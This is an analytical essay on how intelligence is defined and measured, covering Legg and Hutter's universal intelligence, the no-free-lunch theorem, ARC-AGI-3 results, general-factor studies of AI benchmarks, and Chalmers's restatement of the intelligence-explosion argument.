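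A more serious worry is that the measure gives simple environments so much weight. If chess took 1,000 more bits to describe than a coin-guessing game, the coin game would count 2^1000 times as much. A system excellent at medicine and engineering could score below one slightly quicker to spot trivial patterns. Legg and Hutter reply that an agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones, and so would be powerful by any standard. But a system could be dangerous without a very high score. The "cognitive superpowers" in Bostrom's argument, such as hacking and social manipulation, are skills in complicated environments, which the formula gives very little weight.

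Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor is also open to dispute. The razor is normally a rule about what to believe, but they use it to decide how much each environment counts towards an agent's score. An agent that prefers simple explanations then scores well partly because the measure gives simple environments more weight. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, since by the no-free-lunch theorem no learning method beats any other when all possible problems count equally, but the theorem doesn't establish which weighting is right.

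Legg and Hutter answer that a test should reward sensible choices even if they sometimes end badly. They imagine a questioner who lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each one. Players who say yes get the note, so by the thirteenth round any intelligent player is saying yes. In that round, the questioner instead shoots anyone who says yes. A dim player who has missed the pattern may say no and survive by luck, but we wouldn't call that intelligence. The example is convincing because we know such questioners are rare. It doesn't show that anything rare in our world will also take a long program to describe on the reference machine.

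The score also leaves out the resources an agent uses to think. Kurzweil defines intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, including time, and Lawrence's definition depends on energy. Legg and Hutter reject such conditions. If a rat had human abilities, they argue, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. That seems right about the rat, but a forecast about real machines depends on the resources each gain in ability would require, which Υ doesn't measure.

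### The continuum in *From AGI to ASI*

The measure plays a prominent part in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop after it reaches the human level. Legg and Hutter are among its fourteen authors. The report describes three points on a continuum of machine intelligence. AGI is a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. The endpoint is AIXI, which real systems could only approach.

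Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar for ASI than Bostrom does. An ASI should at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The time limit and the old technology prevent the experts from winning by building an ASI of their own. They do not say what Legg-Hutter score would count as AGI or ASI. They argue that on a continuum they don't need exact thresholds, only a rough description of each level and a significant difference in score between the two.

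The definitions of AGI and ASI hardly depend on the score Υ, because they compare machines with people task by task. The score adds the claim that a single scale runs through both levels and ends at AIXI. The 2015 result undermines this claim, because each reference machine has its own scale with its own AIXI at the top, and the best agent on one scale can be close to the worst on another.

Some of these scales are not continuous either. Leike and Hutter describe a machine that gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment where the agent's first action leads either to full reward forever or to none. Unless an agent picks that action at random, it scores above 0.999 if it chooses correctly and below 0.001 if it doesn't.

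"Twice as smart" also makes little sense on this score. Leike and Hutter think it natural to choose a prior under which an agent that acts at random scores 1/2. No agent can reach 1, so on that scale not even AIXI is twice as intelligent as a random agent. If people do at least as well as chance, Cegłowski's mind "sixty thousand times as smart" as ours is impossible on that scale too. This is not reassuring, because the limit comes from the cap on rewards and implies no limit on what a machine could do to us.

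Genewein and colleagues discuss the choice of reference machine in their DeepMind report, though they don't cite the 2015 paper. They note that people often consider the choice irrelevant in the limit, because any universal machine can simulate any other with a constant overhead. That argument works for prediction, but Leike and Hutter showed that it doesn't carry over to AIXI. Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice may matter in practice, and suggest gathering as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a general predictor or agent on it.

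In effect, this replaces the machine's prior with one learned from the world. This might well fix a dogmatic agent, since the data could include the results of actions the agent would never try itself. But it may not, because, as Genewein and colleagues mention elsewhere, an agent can't always learn what its own actions would cause by watching others act. Somebody also still has to decide which sources are interesting, which is another way of choosing the weights.

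Other recent work changes the ideal agent rather than the score. AIXI is not computable, so no environment it considers contains an AIXI, and it can't reason about itself or another AIXI. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 extension of the theory that allows for other universal agents. They also cite a 2026 paper by Kim and Lee as one of several works showing that prediction could do most of what AIXI does.

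Their best defence against the 2015 result is that they use the score to think about what happens as we judge intelligence on larger and larger classes of tasks, rather than taking it literally. For readers who find "all computable tasks" too broad, they suggest favouring tasks of "current and future human interest", either by excluding all others or by giving them a lower probability. They accept that excluding the others would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal. Under either version, chess and medicine would no longer have to count for less than a trivial coin game, so the score would be closer to what people hope for or fear from AI. But people would again have to decide which tasks matter, which the original measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

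## Whether any intelligence is general

No agent can do well in every computable environment, and some critics go further and argue that no mind is general at all. If they are right, it is unclear what a machine with more general intelligence than ours would be. They often rely on the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997 for search and optimisation. Other versions cover learning. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) states the result they share: no algorithm beats any other when we average performance uniformly over all possible problems of a particular type. People often cite this to argue that no algorithm is general-purpose.

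### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose a source has produced the bits 1, 1, 1, and two predictors guess the next two bits, seeing each bit after guessing it. Majority always guesses the more common bit so far, and Contrarian always guesses the less common one.

| Next two bits | Majority's correct guesses | Contrarian's correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
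| 0, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Every other predictor also averages one correct guess, however it uses the past, because after any history the next bit is 1 in half of the continuations and 0 in the other half. Similarly, *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that no method of classifying unseen examples can do better than random guessing when its results are averaged over all probability distributions.

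The tie depends on giving every continuation the same weight. Suppose instead that the source is a coin that lands one way 90% of the time, and that we start with even odds on which way. After three 1s, the coin is 729 times as likely to favour 1 as to favour 0. Majority will now average about 1.8 correct guesses out of two, and Contrarian about 0.2. Majority works whichever way the coin is biased, as long as the future resembles the past, and that assumption helps with a huge variety of sources.

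Treating all sequences as equally likely amounts to assuming that the world is noise. Programs shorter than 900 bits can produce fewer than one in 2^100 of all thousand-bit sequences, so hardly any have a pattern that would shorten their description by even a tenth. A learner that does badly on the rest has not missed anything it could have learned.

According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, all optimisation methods do equally well on average over a finite set of equally likely problems if and only if the set is "closed under permutation". This means that shuffling the values among the inputs of any problem in the set always gives another problem in the set. When the problem is to find the highest point on a map, for example, walking uphill is a sensible method because neighbouring points in real landscapes have similar heights. Shuffling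 the heights could put the summit of Everest next to the ocean floor, and walking uphill would then be no better than jumping about at random. A set of real landscapes doesn't contain these shuffled ones, and Igel and Toussaint conclude that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition.

The theorem establishes that a learner needs some assumption about the world. It doesn't establish how many useful skills one system can acquire in a world as regular as ours, or what resources that would take. If the theorem ruled out any general intelligence worth worrying about, it would also rule out people being better problem-solvers than chimpanzees. Perhaps we aren't better when averaged over all possible problems, but that average did not determine how humans have affected chimpanzees.

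### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, two of the best-known people in AI argued in public about whether any intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, had said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and its apparent generality is an illusion. He gave the example of chess, saying that "we suck" at it because we lack the memory to search through the possible moves as a computer does.

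Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the kind that Legg and Hutter's score measures. Hassabis accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem forces any finite system to specialise to some degree. But he used "general" to mean that the brain's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines, meaning computers that can run any program.

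The qualification about time and memory weakens this reply a good deal. Given enough time and paper, a person could carry out every step of a chess engine's program. But if the engine examined a million positions a second and the person needed a minute for each, one second of the engine's search would take the person nearly two years without sleep. Very simple machines are also universal in Turing's sense, so universality alone can't make a mind intelligent.

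Hassabis made a stronger point when he said it was remarkable that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is evidence that human abilities range widely, which is compatible with LeCun's example of a skill at which people can get only so good.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

LeCun and three co-authors made the longer case in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., February 2026). They argue that evolution fitted people for survival in the physical world, and that we mistake the skills this required for skill in general. They cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is easy for us and hard for computers, while chess is the other way round. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is in their view good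 only by human standards, since an ordinary modern computer can play far better. People also can't echolocate well, although some animals can.

They then set three tests for any definition of AGI, and argue that the popular definitions each fail at least one:

- **It must be feasible.** Legg and Hutter's definition fails, they say, because no system with finite resources could be strong in all computable environments.
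- **It must be internally consistent,** so a definition of general intelligence has to describe something general. Hassabis has described AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can. This fails because humans are specialised, and because it leaves out physical tasks.
- **It must be assessable.** OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and examiners would need an ever-growing list of tasks to check that.

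The feasibility test is unfair to Legg and Hutter, who proposed a scale for scoring agents, which can be useful even if no agent reaches the top. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system which spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. That would follow if the tasks had nothing in common, but someone who learns arithmetic gets better at both accounting and carpentry. Goldfeder and colleagues accept elsewhere that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, but warn that it can do harm when they compete for the same capacity. Which effect is larger is an empirical question.

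The consistency test is mostly about the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that this is only semantics, and reply that semantics matter a great deal when a field is choosing its goal. That is a reasonable view about research priorities, but renaming AGI would not change what the machine could do.

They reply to Hassabis that people have neither universal intelligence nor the ability to adapt to any computable task. Even if brains are approximately Turing-complete, they say, our memory, time and attention are finite, so we can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions, and we feel general because we can't see our blind spots. Counting functions has the same weakness as the no-free-lunch argument, because nearly all of the 2^1024 ways to assign a yes or no to every string of ten bits are arbitrary tables with no rule to discover. Chess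 is much better evidence, because it has plenty of structure, people care about it, and we are still weak at it. But if the best human player is poor by objective standards, machines have a lot of room to surpass us, which ought to worry anyone who hopes that human ability is near the limit.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can adapt to useful tasks humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. They deliberately leave open what counts as "useful", so their definition doesn't fully pass the third test. Comparing systems that learn different skills at different speeds also raises the problem of weights again.

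### Chollet's definition and ARC-AGI-3

Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to that of François Chollet, an AI researcher who argued against an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. In 2019 Chollet defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking into account what is built into it (its priors), how much practice it gets (its experience) and how far the tasks require it to generalise. Suppose two programs with no built-in strategy both win 60% of their games at a new card game, one after 20 games of practice and the other after two million. Chollet would call the first more intelligent. Legg and Hutter's score, by contrast, counts only the rewards an agent earns.

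Chollet calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense" and wants to compare machines specifically with people. Goldfeder and colleagues find this description contradictory and think human performance is a poor reference point for systems meant to surpass it.

To test his idea, Chollet devised puzzles in which a solver sees a few examples of a transformed grid, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. AI models have nearly saturated the original set, though *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a solver that produces the right grid has acquired the rule as a skill it can reuse on closely related problems. In March 2026, ARC Prize, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, which instead consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. The score depends on how many actions a system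 takes compared with people. The scoring formula squares this ratio, as The Decoder explained at the launch, so a system that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit.

People can solve all of the games. At the release, every leading AI model scored below 1%, and ARC Prize later put the best score at 0.50%. By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model can carry over from one move to the next, and ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the Standard scores as of December: 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra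 and 49.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

These scores understate what the models can do with better memory. The Standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, and GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100%, with an alternative harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. OpenAI had already complained about the official set-up in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's Standard scores are also oddly erratic. It scored 35.2% with its reasoning effort set to "none" and only 17.5% on "low", but at least 96.7% on every setting with the alternative harness. This suggests that the Standard score partly measures note-taking. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to pass with the Standard harness.

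ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. But with the alternative harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed the level. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, so this figure is less settled than the headline scores.

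*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates efficiency in actions with efficiency in learning, but the action count covers only experience within the game. Chollet's definition also accounts for priors and earlier experience, and a model may have trained on many similar puzzles before its first move. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, warns that developers' training data had come to target earlier versions directly. The action count also leaves out the cost of thinking. GPT-6 Astra's best Standard run cost about $26,000, while ARC Prize estimates that a human brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of energy per game. On Lawrence's energy-based definition of intelligence, people may still be well ahead.

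ARC Prize itself doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world is much more open-ended. Faisal says ARC Prize plans its next test for early 2027. That test is supposed to require new ideas, which is closer to the ability Hassabis had in mind when he praised people for inventing chess.

### Specialists can be dangerous too

Goldfeder and colleagues reject the word "general", but the machine they want to build could learn to beat us at any task we can do. That includes hacking, persuasion and AI research, which are among the abilities Bostrom's argument requires. A system that can master hacking in an afternoon is not much safer than one that already has the skill.

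Goldfeder and colleagues expect the best results from separate specialists, and say that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't also fold laundry. Several narrow systems, each under human direction, might well be easier to control than one system that does everything. But the definition of SAI does not require this separation. They allow that one system might match the specialists if it contained specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. They also suggest combining specialists into larger systems where necessary. From the outside, either arrangement could look a lot like the general intelligence they say is a myth.

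LeCun has another reason for not fearing such machines, unrelated to generality. "It's not because something is intelligent that it wants to dominate," he said on the podcast. Bostrom could agree, since the orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals. But instrumental convergence would still give him a reason to fear a machine with no desire to dominate anyone.

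## What tests of people and AI models show about a common factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported this in 1904, and researchers have since found the same pattern in many populations and with many kinds of test. If AI systems show it too, a single score could summarise much of their ability, even though no single ranking is perfect.

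### The general factor in people

Spearman proposed that a single variable, "general intelligence" or g, lies behind the pattern. Psychologists can extract a general factor from test results in three steps:

1. Give many people a varied set of tests, and rescale the scores so that every test has the same average and spread.
2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of tests, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.
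3. Find the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from person to person. Statisticians call this the first principal component. Its share of the total variance shows how well one number summarises all the scores.

Factor analysis is a close relative of this method that also allows each test some variation of its own, such as measurement error.

If K tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K, so ten tests that correlate at 0.5 give a share of 55%. Human results are similar. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the usual share at 40–60%. He adds that general factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and that g strongly predicts job performance and educational attainment.

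When all the correlations are positive, the first component gives every test a positive weight. It describes the correlations but doesn't show what causes them. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed an explanation that needs no general ability. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on a random 500 of them. Any two tests will share about 250, half of what each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. Ten such tests produce a general factor that accounts for 55% of the variance, although nothing in the mind corresponds to it.

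In 2006, van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities help one another to grow. For example, a child who reads well learns more words, which makes reading easier. Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory (2016) holds that different tests require some of the same mental processes, such as those that control attention. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical regularity, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes it. Thomson and the later theorists accept a form of psychometric g but deny that psychological g exists.

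This dispute has limited bearing on Cegłowski's question, because intelligence could grow under either theory. If Thomson was right, no single feature of the brain sets a person's intelligence, but someone with more of the 1,000 small abilities will still do better on most tests. If the mutualists are right, progress in one ability speeds up progress in others.

The general factor doesn't give us a ratio scale, though. An IQ score compares a person with the rest of the population, so an IQ of 140 is not twice an IQ of 70 in any useful sense. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* notes that even the step from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100.

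### Intelligence and strength

The blogger Scott Alexander defends the ordinary use of "intelligence" on Astral Codex Ten by comparing it with physical strength. He cites figures showing that different measures of strength correlate, so people with strong arms usually have strong legs too. We know what it means to say that a weightlifter is stronger than a toddler, even though there is no organ of strength and no correct formula for combining a bench press with a grip test.

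One of his readers makes a similar point about g, saying that it commits us to little more than the correlations and the likelihood that they have common causes. Another agrees that philosophical doubts about the concept are a bad reason to deny that AI could become more intelligent, but thinks this establishes only growth over time, not an intelligence explosion. That seems right, because a summary can be useful without having meaningful units, and whether growth looks steady or explosive depends on the units.

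A third reader complains that everyone models AI on a person, which is like thinking of a car as a "superhorse". This reader expects AI to have many abilities far beyond ours and to lack others altogether. The comparison with strength supports this objection. Lifting and throwing ability go together in people because both depend on many of the same muscles and on similar training. A forklift can lift more than any weightlifter but can't throw a ball, because the correlation holds for human bodies and forklifts are built differently. Similarly, g describes which abilities go together in people, so we have to test AI systems separately.

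### Common factors in AI models

In these studies, AI models take the place of people, and benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules, take the place of tests. The early results disagreed about how many factors there are. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes three of them:

- In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension.
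- In 2024, Ilić and Gignac tried to fit the broad abilities that psychologists find in people, such as fluid reasoning, and failed. A model with one factor common to all the tests fitted much better.
- Ruan and colleagues, also in 2024, used principal components to predict how models would do on new tasks. The first three covered nearly 97% of the variance, and the first alone about 80%.

Ilić and Gignac preferred to call their common factor "achievement", because it seemed to reflect what the models had learned more than an ability to solve new problems. The *ADELE technical blog* treats the disagreement over whether there is one factor or three as a sign that AI researchers have not yet assembled a broad enough set of tests, a job that took psychologists decades.

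Larger and more recent studies mostly find one dominant factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports a single factor across the benchmarks of a popular leaderboard, with some leftover correlations between tests of similar content. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also finds one. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds roughly the same.

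| Study | AI models | Tests | Share of the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 34 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | about 80% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | benchmarks created since 2023 | about half |

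These percentages are not strictly comparable. Those for Burnell and Kearns are shares of the variance that all the factors explain together, while the others are shares of the total variance. Using fewer tests also tends to give a higher percentage. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the first component explains 60% of the variance with five tests but only 51% with forty. Epoch AI also had to fill in missing scores using those of similar models, which probably adds some agreement to the data.

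Still, the common factor in AI models looks at least as strong as the one in people. On the benchmarks in these studies, calling one of today's models "more capable" than another therefore means a good deal, which counts against the view that the phrase means nothing.

### Why the scores rise together

A strong common factor can arise because the people or models tested differ in age. In a primary school, children with bigger feet know more words because they are older. Similarly, Epoch AI warns that benchmarks will correlate more strongly when their scores span many years, since models released years apart perform differently on almost any task.

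To test how much this matters, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below it. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. Models that score well for their release date on one benchmark therefore tend to do so on the others. With only 19 models, the exact figures are fairly uncertain.

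Model size is another possible explanation. Kearns, in a master's thesis at Oxford, analysed open models with under one billion to over 140 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Scores on his 19 kinds of task had an average rank correlation of 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after he removed the part that size could predict. The correlations between some pairs of tasks became slightly negative, but most of the average correlation remained.

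Kearns further argues that the dominant factor largely reflects model size. When he built size into his analysis and also rescaled the scores, two factors, with 41% and 36%, replaced the one with 72%. But rescaling alone gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. So his result is better evidence that the dominance of one factor, like the ranking of systems by their average scores, depends on how we scale the scores.

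It is also not obvious that we should control for model size. Muscle mass helps explain why a person's arms and legs are both strong, but we wouldn't call strength an illusion for that reason. If adding parameters, data and computing power improves a model at nearly everything, then developers can raise general ability, which is what worries people who expect superintelligence. Controlling for size tests a separate question, whether models of the same size still differ in general ability.

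Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers who improve it improve performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because customers want models that can do everything and developers work on each ability. Benchmark results would look much the same in both worlds.

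Models that score high on Epoch AI's second component are good at tasks that require many steps of action, such as operating a computer, but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest are all Claude models, made by Anthropic, so Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness". GPT-5 is at the opposite end. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and similar work, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, though the component is only on the border of statistical significance.

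The difference matters for the argument that an intelligence explosion would lead to world domination. In the deep world, a machine that improved itself at AI research would also get better at hacking and persuasion. In the contingent world, someone would have to train it in each of those skills. This would be slower and give people more chances to notice, although a machine good enough at AI research might do the training itself.

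Krakauer thinks the common factor is already weakening as companies specialise. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models from 2023 and early 2024, and 77% among seven from later in 2024. His most striking figure, 64%, comes from only four models. But average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two groups of seven. When models score near the top of a test, they differ less and chance explains more of the remaining differences, which by itself lowers the correlations.

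Krakauer also reports that once he takes out the common factor, most of the remaining correlations are negative, and he infers that models gain in one ability at the expense of another. This inference is weak, because taking out a common factor produces negative correlations automatically. His five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, so the leftover parts of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model with a positive leftover on one benchmark must have negative ones elsewhere. If the leftovers vary by about the same amount on each benchmark, their average correlation has to be close to −0.25, and Krakauer's figure is −0.24.

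### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI has turned the common factor into a score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 39 benchmarks. It uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) for comparing models that have never been tested on the same benchmarks. Old benchmarks can't distinguish between new models once they all get nearly full marks. But if some models have been tested on both an old benchmark and its replacement, their scores show how much harder the new one is, so models tested on only one of the two can also be compared.

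The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare candidates who answered different questions. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

and a computer finds the values that best fit all the results at once. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model with an index of 130 should then score about 27%, and one with an index of 150 about 73%.

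Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, as *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, explains. Those two numbers are a convention, so GPT-5's roughly 15% higher score doesn't mean it is 15% smarter.

We could also replace the scale with one on which progress looks different. Let S = e^(C/10) and T = e^(D/10). The expected score on the benchmark above becomes S/(S + T), and every prediction stays the same, but a model that was 20 points ahead of another is now about 7.4 times as capable. If we use e^(C/5) and e^(D/5) instead, it is about 55 times as capable, and a small change to the formula keeps the predictions the same. No benchmark result can show which ratio is correct. Steady yearly gains on the index become exponential growth on either new scale, the reverse of what relabelling did to Bostrom's growth curve.

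The index has no maximum, but this too comes from the formula and doesn't show that ability can rise for ever. Scores on each benchmark still can't exceed 100%.

The index is better suited to comparing general-purpose models, which it seems to summarise well. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, not far below the 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category. But a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is excellent in its own field. A low score therefore doesn't guarantee safety, since a model that was good only at hacking might get one.

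### Uneven profiles

A common factor describes how models differ from one another, so it can miss a weakness that they all share. To find such gaps, we need a list of abilities that doesn't depend on what current models can do. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) count an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. They list ten areas of cognition, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of factor analyses of human tests. The theory places g at the top, broad abilities below it, and narrow skills at the bottom.

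Each area is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
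| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 in every area and better in seven, so it comes out ahead whatever positive weights we use. Its total score, however, depends heavily on the weights. GPT-5 gets 29 out of 30 points (97%) on knowledge, literacy and mathematics, but only 28 out of 70 (40%) on the other seven areas. The total alone might suggest that GPT-5 is a bit more than half as able as an educated adult at most things, but hardly any of its individual scores are near that level.

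Hendrycks and colleagues use equal weights to reward breadth, and admit that other weights would be reasonable. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system scoring 90% for speed and 0% for long-term memory storage would gain nine points from its speed, as if that made up for being unable to retain anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile.

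They also compare the mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power. As *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out, their overall score is an arithmetic mean, which fits this comparison badly. A geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together) would have given both models zero. That would be too harsh, since GPT-5 is plainly useful, but it shows how much the 57% depends on the choice of formula.

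Developers can also work around a gap without closing it, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". A model that can't form lasting memories can still read a huge amount of text each session, including notes from earlier ones, and a model that misremembers facts can search the web. They argue that these methods give an illusion of generality and will fail on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience. But people also rely on notebooks and search engines, and we don't usually call their competence an illusion. To find out what a system can do in the world, we should test it with its tools.

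*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that choosing the areas in advance prevents anyone from passing a system by testing it only on what it does well. But the scoring covers ten areas without requiring a system to cope with unfamiliar conditions. The areas are also the ones in which people differ, and a list drawn up for people may omit abilities that matter in machines, such as a system's ability to work with thousands of copies of itself.

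The scores are from October 2025, and the rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that newer models have narrowed some of the gaps. But the zeros for long-term memory storage show a limit of any common factor. If every model scores zero on a test, the results don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything and the test has no effect on the factor. Similarly, a factor analysis of manual skill would not reveal how much hands matter, because nearly everyone has two. A developer who gave one model a good long-term memory could make it far more capable than its rivals, and we couldn't have predicted by how much from the earlier correlations.

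## Whether the danger depends on a definition

People who expect catastrophe often answer the complaint about definitions by saying that their argument doesn't need the word "intelligence". In MIRI's January 2017 reply to Cegłowski, Matthew Gray says that the debate changes little if we paraphrase terms like "general intelligence". He accepts that the argument uses vague terms but denies that it uses them in more than one sense.

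An argument can be good even if one of its terms is vague, meaning that the term has borderline cases. Nobody can say exactly how much rain is heavy, but "Heavy rain floods this road, and the council closes the road when it floods, so heavy rain closes the road" is still a good argument. An equivocal term has two meanings, and an argument fails if it switches between them, as "Banks lend money, and the Thames has two banks, so the Thames has two lenders" does with "bank". Vagueness doesn't cause this problem, though it can make the premises harder to check.

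Gray's own paraphrase starts from the claim that some problem-solving abilities help with many kinds of problem. People who have more working memory or think faster do better at almost all demanding mental tasks. Humans can build submarines, particle accelerators and medicines, and mice can't, yet our brains evolved to solve very different problems and have no separate modules for marine engineering, particle physics and biochemistry. Abilities this broad help with planning and invention, which are useful for winning conflicts. Gray adds that machines are easier to redesign and copy than brains.

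The point about working memory has the same weakness as the general factor in psychology, since abilities that are correlated in people may not be correlated in machines. Submarines are a better example because they show that at least one kind of mind has abilities that transfer to problems far from those it evolved to solve. But the transfer isn't automatic, since a marine engineer needs years of training and relies on what earlier engineers wrote down.

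Gray ends with five propositions and says that if he stopped believing any of them, he would have more sympathy for Cegłowski's case. They include the claims that more computational ability leads to more power, and that an agent can grow in power without growing in benevolence. None of the five contains the word "intelligence". But some of the terms he uses instead, such as "capability levels" and "general problem solver", are about as loose, so a critic could fairly ask which capabilities he means.

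### Chalmers's explosion without intelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, had already given a more careful restatement. He first sets out Good's argument on the assumption that we can measure intelligence, then drops the assumption and uses two capacities instead:

- **G** is a capacity that helps to produce more of itself. Chalmers suggests programming ability, since better programmers can write systems that are better at programming.
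- **H** is a capacity we care about, such as some specific kind of reasoning.

He needs two premises. The first is that G is self-amplifying, starting from us. We can create a system with more G than we have, and any increase in a system's G raises the G of the best system it can create by at least the same proportion. If one system has 10% more G than another, for example, the best system it can create has at least 10% more G than the best the other can create. The second premise is that G "loosely tracks" H, so that a large enough increase in G always brings any given level of H. It follows that both capacities will rise far beyond the human level unless a disaster, a shortage of resources or a lack of motivation prevents it.

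Suppose, with invented numbers, that human programmers have a G of 100 and the best system they can create has a G of 110. That system has 1.1 times as much G as its programmers, so it can create one with at least 1.1 × 110 = 121. After 49 such generations, G has grown more than a hundredfold. If H becomes dangerous only when G has grown a thousandfold, reaching that point takes 73 generations.

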